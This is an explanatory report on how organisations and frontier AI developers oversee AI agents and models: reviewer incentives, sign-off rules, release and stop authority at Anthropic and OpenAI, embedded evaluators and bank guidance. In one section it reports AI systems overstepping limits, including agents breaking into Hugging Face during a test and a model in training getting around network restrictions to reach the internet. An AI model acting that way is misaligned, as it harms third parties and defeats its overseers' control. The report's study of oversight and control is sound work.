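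The choice of reviewer matters as well as the number of reviewers. *On Autopilot?* (2026), which covers open-source projects, found that 67.5% of pull requests made by a person with AI came from people who did not own the code they were changing. Most closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. A cautious project would scrutinize their changes more, since a newcomer using an agent may understand neither the old code nor the new. But newcomers may have submitted smaller and safer changes, which need less review.

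### Reported sign-off rules at Amazon

One remedy is to require approval from someone more senior. Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in March 2026, including one that lasted six hours. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that senior vice president Dave Treadwell planned to require junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes.

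Amazon says it introduced no such requirement. It also says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, according to the company, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems then let the mistake spread further than it should have.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes further reporting that complicates this account. The Financial Times found that an early version of a document for an internal meeting blamed "GenAI-assisted changes" for some incidents, but the reference was removed before the meeting. CNBC reported that Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Amazon could have added some friction without requiring senior approval, so whether it introduced the sign-off rule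 remains disputed.

Such a rule could make sense for the code that runs the checkout, where a mistake can stop sales for hours. Based on the earlier sign-off calculation, it is less likely to be worthwhile for routine changes. Senior engineers have limited time, and they may start approving changes without reading them if agents triple the number. Limiting the rule to critical code would reduce that risk.

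If Amazon's account is correct, a rule covering only AI-written code would not have applied to the incident. The engineer acted on bad advice, so the company would have needed to review the action, regardless of who or what wrote the code. Tighter limits on what one engineer could change might have helped more.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a similar problem in an earlier incident involving an AI agent. The Stack reports that AWS blamed an engineer's unexpectedly broad access rights and then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. AWS did not specify who counts as a peer, so a colleague with the same deadline and no knowledge of the system would satisfy the rule but might not be an effective check.

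### Naming an owner and setting limits

Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which covers agents in all kinds of organisations, on 22 January 2026. *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, by the law firm CMS, describes it as a guide to best practice. According to the digital ministry MDDI's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, organisations should limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before using it. They should also define the significant points at which a human must approve what it does.

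According to a summary on Mondaq, the framework recommends dividing responsibility among decision makers, product teams and cybersecurity teams, and using contracts to settle what outside suppliers must do. It also recommends regular audits and live monitoring, because automation bias can weaken human approval. Dividing responsibility can leave gaps, as it did in Gaube and colleagues' hiring example. A company can reduce this risk by naming one person who answers for each agent, even if several teams help run it.

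In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises the country's banks and insurers, proposed guidelines on AI risk that cover agents as well as other AI. The draft would make boards and senior managers responsible for overseeing AI risk. The authority would also expect firms to keep an inventory of the AI they use, which matters for agents because a bank can't assign an owner to an agent it doesn't know about.

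The owner then has to decide how much the agent may do alone. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats this as a deliberate design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. A capable agent can still have narrow permissions. Suppose a shop uses one to answer customers' complaints. The owner might set these limits:

| Action | Permission | Human check |
|---|---|---|
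| Read a customer's orders | Allowed | None, unless a problem arises |
| Refund up to £50 | Allowed | The owner reads a sample each week |
| Refund more than £50 | Allowed after approval | A supervisor reads the complaint first |
| Change a customer's bank details | Blocked | Staff make the change themselves |

These limits apply to one action at a time, so an agent can still do a great deal of damage through many small actions. A fault that caused 1,000 wrong refunds of £50 overnight would cost £50,000 without breaking any rule in the table. The shop therefore also needs an escalation trigger, a condition that stops the agent and alerts a person. If the trigger were £2,000 of refunds in a day, the same fault would cost at most £2,000 before somebody looked at it. Someone would have to be on call to respond, or customers owed a refund would wait until morning.

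The person who sets an AI agent's permissions should not be the one most inconvenienced by them. If a company leaves these settings to each user, it in effect lets its overseers decide how much oversight to do. In Anthropic's data, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission prompt. Administrators can set a default for the whole organisation and disable auto mode.

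### How many agents can one person supervise?

Nobody appears to have established a safe number. Simple arithmetic gives an upper limit. If an agent works alone for *w* minutes and then needs *c* minutes of checking, one person can keep at most

(*w* + *c*) / *c*

agents busy. With 45 minutes of work and 15 minutes of checking, the limit is four. If the supervisor cuts each check to five minutes, it rises to ten. She seems much more productive, but each piece of work now gets a third of the attention.

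The real limit is lower, because a supervisor needs breaks and time to remember what each agent was doing, and several agents may need attention at once. The limit also depends heavily on the work. In Anthropic's study, the median Claude Code turn took about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% took more than 45 minutes. Someone who spends 45 seconds checking each 45-second turn can keep only two agents busy. Long tasks let her supervise more agents, but also give each agent more time to compound a mistake before she sees it.

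The closest field evidence comes from *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which examined code review in open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. About 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use had a formal review by another person. The rate was below 30% for contributors classed as "fleet operators", a term that suggests people running many agents. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use, so some of the gap reflects who these people are or what they work on. Someone may also have read the code without leaving a formal review.

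Waymo's ratio of one assistant to 43 vehicles is a poor guide to how many AI agents one person can supervise, because the assistants don't monitor the cars. An employer could look for its own limit by planting errors in agents' work, then giving a supervisor more agents until she starts to miss more of the errors. The limit would apply only to that kind of work, and the employer would have to repeat the test when the agents changed.

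## Who can stop or release a model at a frontier AI developer?

Frontier developers use agents in their own research, so they too have to decide who may halt one. Unlike ordinary employers, they also have to decide whether to release a new model and whether to stop a training run that has already cost a great deal of money. Anthropic and OpenAI have published more detailed rules for releasing models than for stopping training runs.

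### How Anthropic decides

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) contains the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risks. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that assesses the dangers of its models and explains whether the benefits justify them. Each report goes through four steps.

| Step | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Anthropic's own experts | Assess the risks and write the report |
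| Criticism | Other staff, and usually trusted outsiders | Look for weak methods and missing evidence |
| Decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Judge whether the assessment is adequate and settle any plans to develop or deploy models |
| Notification | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Receive the decision, the report and the internal criticism |

The trust is a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who can elect a majority of its board. The trust and the board normally hear about a decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. They can object, but Baum and Laux would class this role as supervision rather than approval.

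Anthropic's board and trust must both approve the report when the marginal risk argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This is the argument that a model adds little danger because rival models would create much of the same danger anyway.

The extra check is sensible because every developer can truthfully argue that most of the risk would remain if it alone stopped. Suppose four companies each have a model that adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. If only one stopped, three points would remain. If all four go ahead, the public bears four points of risk, although each company thinks its own decision made little difference.

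The policy does not specify who judges whether marginal risk played a major role. The chief executive and the officer probably do, since they decide first, and they could avoid needing approval by treating marginal risk as a minor factor. The board and the trust also receive the internal criticism, which gives them some chance of noticing if this happens.

Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with every model. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks, but the policy doesn't require the four steps for these analyses. The officer's duty to approve relevant deployment decisions is the main internal check that the policy guarantees for such a release.

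### When must Anthropic stop?

Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised to delay development and deployment in only two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second is when all the competitors with such models can make that argument and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions.

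Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones will set the pace of development. This is a serious argument, but it makes the duty to stop depend on what Anthropic knows about its rivals, which the company admits will often be too little. Anthropic can still pause in other cases and promises to "strongly consider" doing so.

The rules can also change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. One of the July changes revised the definition of automated AI research, which determines when the two promises apply. Anthropic said the threshold was hard to define. That is believable, but the people the rule restrains still propose its wording.

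### The Responsible Scaling Officer

The officer approves decisions about models, oversees the policy's implementation and resources, checks major contracts against it, interprets unclear passages and handles reports of violations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish was the first to hold the post. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the company's chief science officer, took over in October 2024.

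A co-founder understands the models and would be hard for a chief executive to ignore. But a chief science officer who approves a model is judging the work of the research organisation he helps lead, and co-founders own part of the company. Chief AI officers in US agencies face a milder version of this conflict. The policy does not specify who appoints or can dismiss the officer.

Employees who think Anthropic has broken the policy can report it anonymously, and they don't have to tell the officer. At least one of the executives who receive reports must not work under the officer. If the complaint is about the officer's own conduct, a board member must also receive it. The board gets a summary of all reports every quarter and must hear promptly about any reports Anthropic has substantiated that involve a serious safety risk. Anthropic (2026) says that in March 2026 it also published a way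 for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

These channels work only if employees know enough to complain. Anthropic must give the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees. Until July, everyone with regular clearance was entitled to it. They now get a lightly redacted version, a change Anthropic made to protect highly sensitive information as the company grew. Two hundred readers is still a lot, but the policy doesn't require any of them to work outside the teams whose models the report assesses.

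About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The firm could find that the officer never signed a report, but it would not examine whether a decision to sign one was good.

### Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers

Anthropic must also have outside experts review the substance of a Risk Report when the report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version omits information a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to demand a review in other cases.

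Reviewers must understand how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead. The reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The people doing the review, and everyone above them in the organisation, must also have no such interest and no close personal relationship with anyone at Anthropic. The trust must approve the choice of reviewer, so the chief executive alone can't pick a friendly one.

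The rule on income is weaker. The policy's example of whom to avoid is teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. A firm that earned 90% of its income from AI developers could pass that test but would still have a strong reason not to offend them.

The timing of the outside review is a bigger weakness. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the trust, and asks them to publish comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the officer have normally made their decision. Anthropic wants to work towards finishing the outside review before the board and the trust consider the report, but doesn't yet require this.

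### Who has the last word at OpenAI?

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company staff, examines the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership then decides whether to release the model. The Safety and Security Committee oversees this process. It is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company.

OpenAI's documents show a more complicated arrangement than some reports, which give the committee the final say on releases. One such report is Сизов's *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reporting. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California law and the EU's code of practice. Section 6, on responsibility, names the OpenAI companies that are legally responsible in each place and refers readers to Appendix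 B of the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company governs deployment.

Appendix B of OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework gives the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, the final decision on whether to release a model and whether to accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the full board can reverse a decision. OpenAI had announced in September 2024 that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release. Under the terms on which Delaware's attorney general accepted the company's restructuring in October 2025, the committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.

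The chief executive makes the final decision to release a model, but the committee can stop a release. Like Anthropic's board in the ordinary case, the committee supervises releases, but its approval is not required. A launch can therefore go ahead if the committee is slow or poorly informed.

OpenAI is revising these rules. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new Preparedness Framework was coming. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability.

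In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The same three groups remain in place, but the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. The wording does not specify which decisions the group sees.

The quality of a recommendation also depends on who prepares the evidence. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). If staff did move to other teams, they might still do the same assessments, but possibly for managers who also had products to launch.

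### Paul Christiano joins the committee

In September 2026 the AI researcher Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, which Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University chairs. Christiano helped develop a standard method of training language models on human feedback at OpenAI, where he worked from 2017 to 2021. He later founded a research organisation that studies whether a model might threaten the people who made it.

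In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the wider industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

As a committee member, Christiano can question technical evidence himself instead of relying on the company's summary. Raj (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that he also attends the commercial company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He may therefore learn about a planned launch early enough for the committee to act. But he is only one member of the committee, and he has other work, including advising the US government.

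### Who can remove the decision-makers?

Other developers give less power to people outside management. In its February 2025 safety framework, Google DeepMind assigned the review of serious risks to internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council. Meta's framework of the same month left release decisions to a leadership team. At xAI, Elon Musk runs and controls the company.

| Developer | Who decides on a release | Who can ultimately remove them | Do they also answer for products? |
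|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, whose majority the trust can elect | Chief executive: yes; officer: depends on other posts held |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a designee | The non-profit foundation, which appoints the company's directors | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Executives, after internal councils review the risks | Alphabet, its parent company | Yes |
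| Meta | Senior leaders | Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most shareholder votes | Yes |
| xAI | Executives under Musk | Musk | Yes |

Anthropic and OpenAI are unusual because people who don't represent ordinary shareholders can remove the chief executive. This power is hard to use, as OpenAI's board found when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Most employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had voted against him then left the board. A committee that wants to stop a release has to consider whether staff and investors would accept its decision.

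At Meta and xAI, a safety official who disagrees with the person in control can only persuade him or resign. The person in control can act quickly in an emergency because he doesn't need anyone else's agreement, but each company's safety depends heavily on one man's judgment.

### What the 2026 pauses revealed

Several incidents and delays in 2026 tested these arrangements. During a test in July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August incident report. In September, a model in training got around network restrictions and reached the internet, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the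 October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

| Case | How the problem came to light | What the company stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, 11–13 July | The victim disclosed it; OpenAI traced it to its agents four days later | Some of OpenAI's training before deployment | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| Internet access, 20 September | OpenAI reported it | Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days |
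| GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits | A planned public release | OpenAI was still holding it back on 18 November |
| Anthropic's delay | Anthropic says no incident prompted it | The first stage of training for new advanced models | Six weeks |

The last case comes from the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting.

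These cases show that developers can halt expensive work and delay products, but it is harder to tell whether their formal structures caused the pauses. OpenAI presents the pauses as company decisions, and it is not publicly clear whether Altman, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee insisted on any of them. The public is also more likely to hear about a release that a company cancels than about a warning that it overrules.

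On 9 November, according to OpenAI's *Safety* news page, the company introduced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads. It can cut off a research workload's output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction, without relying on each research team to build its own off switch. But in July, about nine days passed between the start of the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's discovery that its agents were probably involved, and a faster switch would have saved almost none of that time.

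Control Room will help most if the people who watch the agents are allowed to use it without first finding an executive. OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring to cover all internal uses in which models have tools, which could bring warnings sooner. This monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin, and a company under pressure to release models may be tempted to cut it after a year with few incidents.

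Developers also need rules for restarting. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the safety of any frontier training run before continuing it, if the run uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for success. Ideally, the documentation would be a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation. The proposal resembles the requirement for a written decision before work resumes on an offshore platform. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and is still preparing a framework for them.

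### Embedded outside evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would take part. They focus mainly on alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

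| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Bad behaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a longer study may follow in 2027 |
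| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI provides computing power and a workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff involved and decides on any request for further access. It can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the public report, and Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

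These restrictions limit what the public will learn about the newest models. But the Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings, and Transluce can take disputes over access directly to it. This is probably the most valuable part of the agreement, because the committee, unlike the assessors, can stop a release. Transluce can also reveal which requests OpenAI refused and how each refusal affected its conclusions.

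Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats a similar right to explain its limits publicly as essential to the agreement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

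Critics say the assessors' access falls well short of an employee's, and Transluce agrees that its own is not comparable. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale. She objects that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it but is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

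The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. They might discover that a model hides its intentions without learning that an executive had ignored a warning about it. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed argue that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants to. They have reason to be angry with OpenAI, but they had also worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so they know what outside investigators need.

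### The White House accord and state law

On 29 September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported that month. The accord is voluntary, so the government can't fine a company for ignoring it.

An auditor could fill the gap that thezvi describes by checking whether the people named in a company's rules reviewed each model before its release. OpenAI connects its embedded assessments to the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But those assessments cover models and safeguards, so OpenAI would still need somebody to audit its decisions. A board committee's value depends on who elects the board. At Meta, Zuckerberg could use his votes to replace directors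 who blocked a release he wanted.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. Lawmakers removed a proposed requirement for annual independent audits before passing the Act. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the Act, so breaking the framework's rules could carry a penalty. Anthropic keeps its *Responsible Scaling Policy* separate from the documents it uses for legal compliance.

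California also sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. OpenAI can contest these allegations. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal messages that an embedded assessor may not see, but it may take years, and by then the models involved will be obsolete.

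### Should insiders or outsiders decide?

No single group at a frontier developer clearly has the competence, incentives and influence that effective challenge requires. Safety staff know the systems best and can act within minutes, but they work for the executives whose plans they may have to oppose. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. Anthropic's officer has more power but, as a co-founder, may find it hard to be impartial about the company's most important product. Insiders do sometimes refuse, as when they held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but outsiders have little way of knowing how often they failed to refuse when they should have.

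Outside assessors have better reasons to be frank, though one that wants to be invited back may soften its criticism. Their main weakness is that the company controls what they see. This problem also affects proposals for industry-wide limits. According to InfoCom, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have suggested that developers should have to prove their safeguards are adequate before a model passes an agreed level of capability. They would base these levels partly on how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI calculated its published scores with internal code that outsiders can't check, and its chief scientist accepts that such scores are hard to compare between laboratories.

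The offshore rules suggest a way to combine the two groups. Insiders on duty should be able to stop a model immediately, because they are the only people who can see the problem in time. A release is rarely as urgent, so the company can wait for a body such as OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trust to approve it, with advice from outside assessors. The same body could approve restarting a major training run after a serious incident.

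Developers will object that waiting gives less careful rivals a chance to catch up. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, and a new six-week assessment before restarting would have made it almost four times as long. Assessors who already worked inside the company and knew its systems could answer much sooner, which is a good reason to make their posts permanent and let them see the evidence as it arrives.

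## How are overseers promoted, rewarded and held to account?

An executive who holds back a model can see the sales the company loses, but may never learn whether the delay prevented any harm. Overseers in ordinary jobs have the same difficulty. If a nurse stops a diagnostic program that was about to miss a haemorrhage, her manager's weekly figures include the hour of delay and the backlog, but not the injury she prevented. An overseer who approves everything may look better for years, because a good system makes few errors and some are discovered only after she has changed jobs.

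### What do targets reward?

Ranking overseers by accuracy can put them in the wrong order, even though it seems fair. The table uses the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong. Each error caught counts as a gain of 10, and each correct output rejected counts as a loss of 4.

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Accuracy | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything unread | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | 0 |
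| The overseer in the earlier example | 12 | 49 | 94.3% | −76 |
| An excellent reviewer | 18 | 20 | 97.8% | 100 |

The reviewer who read nothing has the highest accuracy, and the excellent reviewer comes second, even though only her work helped the employer.

An employer that doesn't know which outputs were wrong can't measure reviewers' accuracy, and may instead score them on how often they agree with each other. Suppose only 30% of reviewers would notice a certain invented citation, and two colleagues independently check the same output as a third reviewer. If the third reviewer catches the error, there is a 49% chance that both colleagues missed it and only a 9% chance that both caught it. She therefore loses the most points for catching errors that other people miss, which are the ones the employer most needs her to find.

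Throughput targets penalise her more directly. If a routine check takes one minute, she can finish 60 cases in an hour. If she escalates one case and spends 20 minutes explaining the problem, she finishes 41. She would then miss a bonus that starts at 55 cases an hour, even though she did her job properly.

Paying a reviewer for each intervention would create the opposite problem, since she could earn more by rejecting good outputs. A better scheme would stop timing her during an escalation and score her on planted errors, weighting each kind of mistake by the harm it does. The planted cases would have to stay secret, or reviewers would learn to recognize them instead of learning to find errors.

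### The annotators' ladder

The best-reported career ladder in this kind of work is that of contract workers who label text or rate chatbots' answers for AI developers. They resemble overseers who review outputs afterwards, but they can't stop a model and may never learn what the developer did with their ratings.

In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, published by TIME in January 2023, Billy Perrigo described how the outsourcing company Sama paid workers to label violent and abusive text so that OpenAI could train a filter to detect it. The most junior workers, called agents, took home at least $1.32 an hour after tax, and up to $1.44 if they exceeded all their targets, which included accuracy and speed. Quality analysts, who checked the agents' work, could take home up to $2 an hour if they met their own targets. Promotion from agent to analyst therefore raised maximum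 take-home pay by about 39%.

Workers told TIME they had to read between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama said the figure was 70 and workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour. The difference matters for quality as well as pay, because 70 passages would leave almost eight minutes for each, while 250 would leave about two.

Later reports describe similar pressures on people who rate the answers of newer models. For *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* (2025), the Guardian's Varsha Bansal interviewed people who worked on Google's models through the contractor GlobalLogic. Pay started at $16 an hour for generalist raters and $21 for "super raters", who had more specialised knowledge. One worker said the time allowed for a task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15.

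When two raters disagreed about an answer, they held a "consensus meeting". One worker said the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing the rating. These meetings were the closest thing to an appeal in the workers' accounts, and they would produce high agreement whether or not the final rating was right. A rater who was good at finding obscure errors but bad at arguing would do poorly in them.

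Workers also had little protection when they complained about the job. Wired reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic had laid off more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI products. Two workers complained to the US labour relations board that the company had dismissed them unfairly, one of them after raising the issue of pay. These are allegations, and the layoffs may have had other causes.

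Neither Sama nor GlobalLogic appears to publish the score a rater needs to become a reviewer, or a reviewer needs to become a team lead. Even less is public about how other overseers of AI are promoted. Hospitals, banks and frontier developers may publish an overseer's duties, and sometimes the name of the person in charge, but they rarely disclose why they chose that person. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether people who stop faulty systems generally advance faster or slower than people who don't.

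### Promoting the best performer

In the absence of evidence on AI overseers, the closest large study is of salespeople. *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) tests the idea that organisations keep promoting people until they reach a job they can't do. Sales suits the test because a company can measure how much a person sold before promotion and how much their team sold afterwards.

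The study covered almost 40,000 sales workers at 131 firms, according to *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (2019), the researchers' own summary, reposted by Naked Capitalism. Firms systematically promoted the best salespeople, even though they made worse managers. Fitzgerald (2018), in *The Peter Principle isn't just real, it's costly*, reports that subordinates' sales tended to fall when their new manager had sold well before being promoted. Firms gave too little weight to better predictors of good management, such as how often a salesperson had shared deals with colleagues.

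The firms may have been right to promote their best salespeople, because the prospect of promotion gives everyone a reason to sell more, and the extra sales could be worth the cost of some bad managers. Benson and colleagues estimated that this cost was high, so either the firms were making a mistake or the promise of promotion motivated people a great deal.

The finding applies most directly to people who lead other overseers. A team lead has to coach reviewers and back them when they challenge an output, and these skills have little to do with how fast she reviewed cases. The finding applies less directly to the move from operator to overseer, because the study measured how well people managed others, not how well they noticed a machine's mistakes. But promoting people for their output carries the same risk here, because the analyst who processed the most loans with a bank's AI system may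 be the one who questioned it least.

The defence of these promotions is also weaker for oversight, because salespeople who work harder mostly sell more, while analysts trying to win promotion under a speed target could check less. An employer can avoid the problem by rewarding its fastest analyst with a bonus or a higher grade, and giving the overseer's post to whoever does best on a test of finding errors, like the selection tests discussed earlier.

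### Effective challenge in banks

Bank supervisors have faced a similar problem for longer than most. Banks use mathematical models to decide whom to lend to and how much their investments are worth, and the people who build or profit from a model are poorly placed to criticise it. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It made "effective challenge" the guiding principle for managing model risk, and said that this depended on incentives, competence and influence.

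*Incentives* came partly from separating a model's checkers from its developers. The guidance also recommended tying the checkers' pay and performance reviews to the quality of their work and how critical and unbiased it was. Separate reporting lines could help, but supervisors were to judge independence by actions and outcomes.

*Competence* meant technical skill and familiarity with the business that used the model. *Influence* came from explicit authority, stature in the organisation and support from senior management. A checker's boss needed enough rank to get problems fixed. Banks could demonstrate influence by citing cases in which they had changed a model because somebody had challenged it. This is a useful test for any overseer's job, although a department with very good models might have few cases to cite.

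The 2011 guidance also explains that a model's users make unreliable critics because they tend to question the parts that affect their own results and are less likely to object to an error that benefits them. A loan officer with a sales target will complain when the model turns down a good customer, but may keep quiet when it approves a bad one. An analyst who oversees her own AI agent has a similar conflict if her manager judges her on how much she finishes.

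Under this guidance, banks were to treat overrides as evidence about the model, recording the reasons for each one and tracking how it turned out. If overrides were frequent or consistently improved the results, the model probably needed revision. This made an override less risky for the person who made it, since the bank learned something from it even if the outcome was bad.

### What replaced the guidance in 2026?

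On 17 April 2026 the agencies withdrew the 2011 guidance. The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps effective challenge but describes it differently. It doesn't cover generative and agentic AI. In November the OCC issued a separate framework to help its examiners assess those systems.

| | 2011 guidance | April 2026 guidance | November 2026 framework |
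|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | Quantitative models in general | Complex models, including AI that is neither generative nor agentic | Mainly generative and agentic AI |
| What a reviewer needs | Incentives, competence, influence | Expertise, independence, standing and influence | Expertise, information, authority, capacity |
| Rewards | Pay and appraisal tied to critical review | Warns of misaligned incentives between reporting lines | Rewards are not among the four needs |
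| Force | Guidance for banks and their examiners | Ignoring it brings no supervisory criticism by itself | Creates no new requirements |

Replacing incentives with independence can leave reviewers without a reason to look for faults. Working in a separate department under a different manager protects a reviewer who criticizes, but it doesn't encourage her to do so if her salary is the same whether she finds ten faults or none. The April guidance does mention conflicting incentives between developers and reviewers, so a bank that takes it seriously could still look at pay. The guidance's section on monitoring no longer asks banks to track overrides.

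The agencies expect the April guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors can still act if poor management of a model breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe. The OCC argues that good practice depends on a bank's size and how it uses models. This is reasonable, because a small bank with two simple models has little need for a department to challenge them. But a reviewer who wants more time or a better reporting line can no longer tell her boss that the bank may face criticism for ignoring the guidance.

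The November framework deals more directly with the problems of overseeing AI agents. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*, a reviewer must be able to evaluate, reject, modify or halt what the system does, and clicking a button to approve it does not necessarily count as oversight. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that having too many approvals to handle or too little time to step in may undermine oversight. An examiner could therefore question a throughput target even though the framework does not prohibit one.

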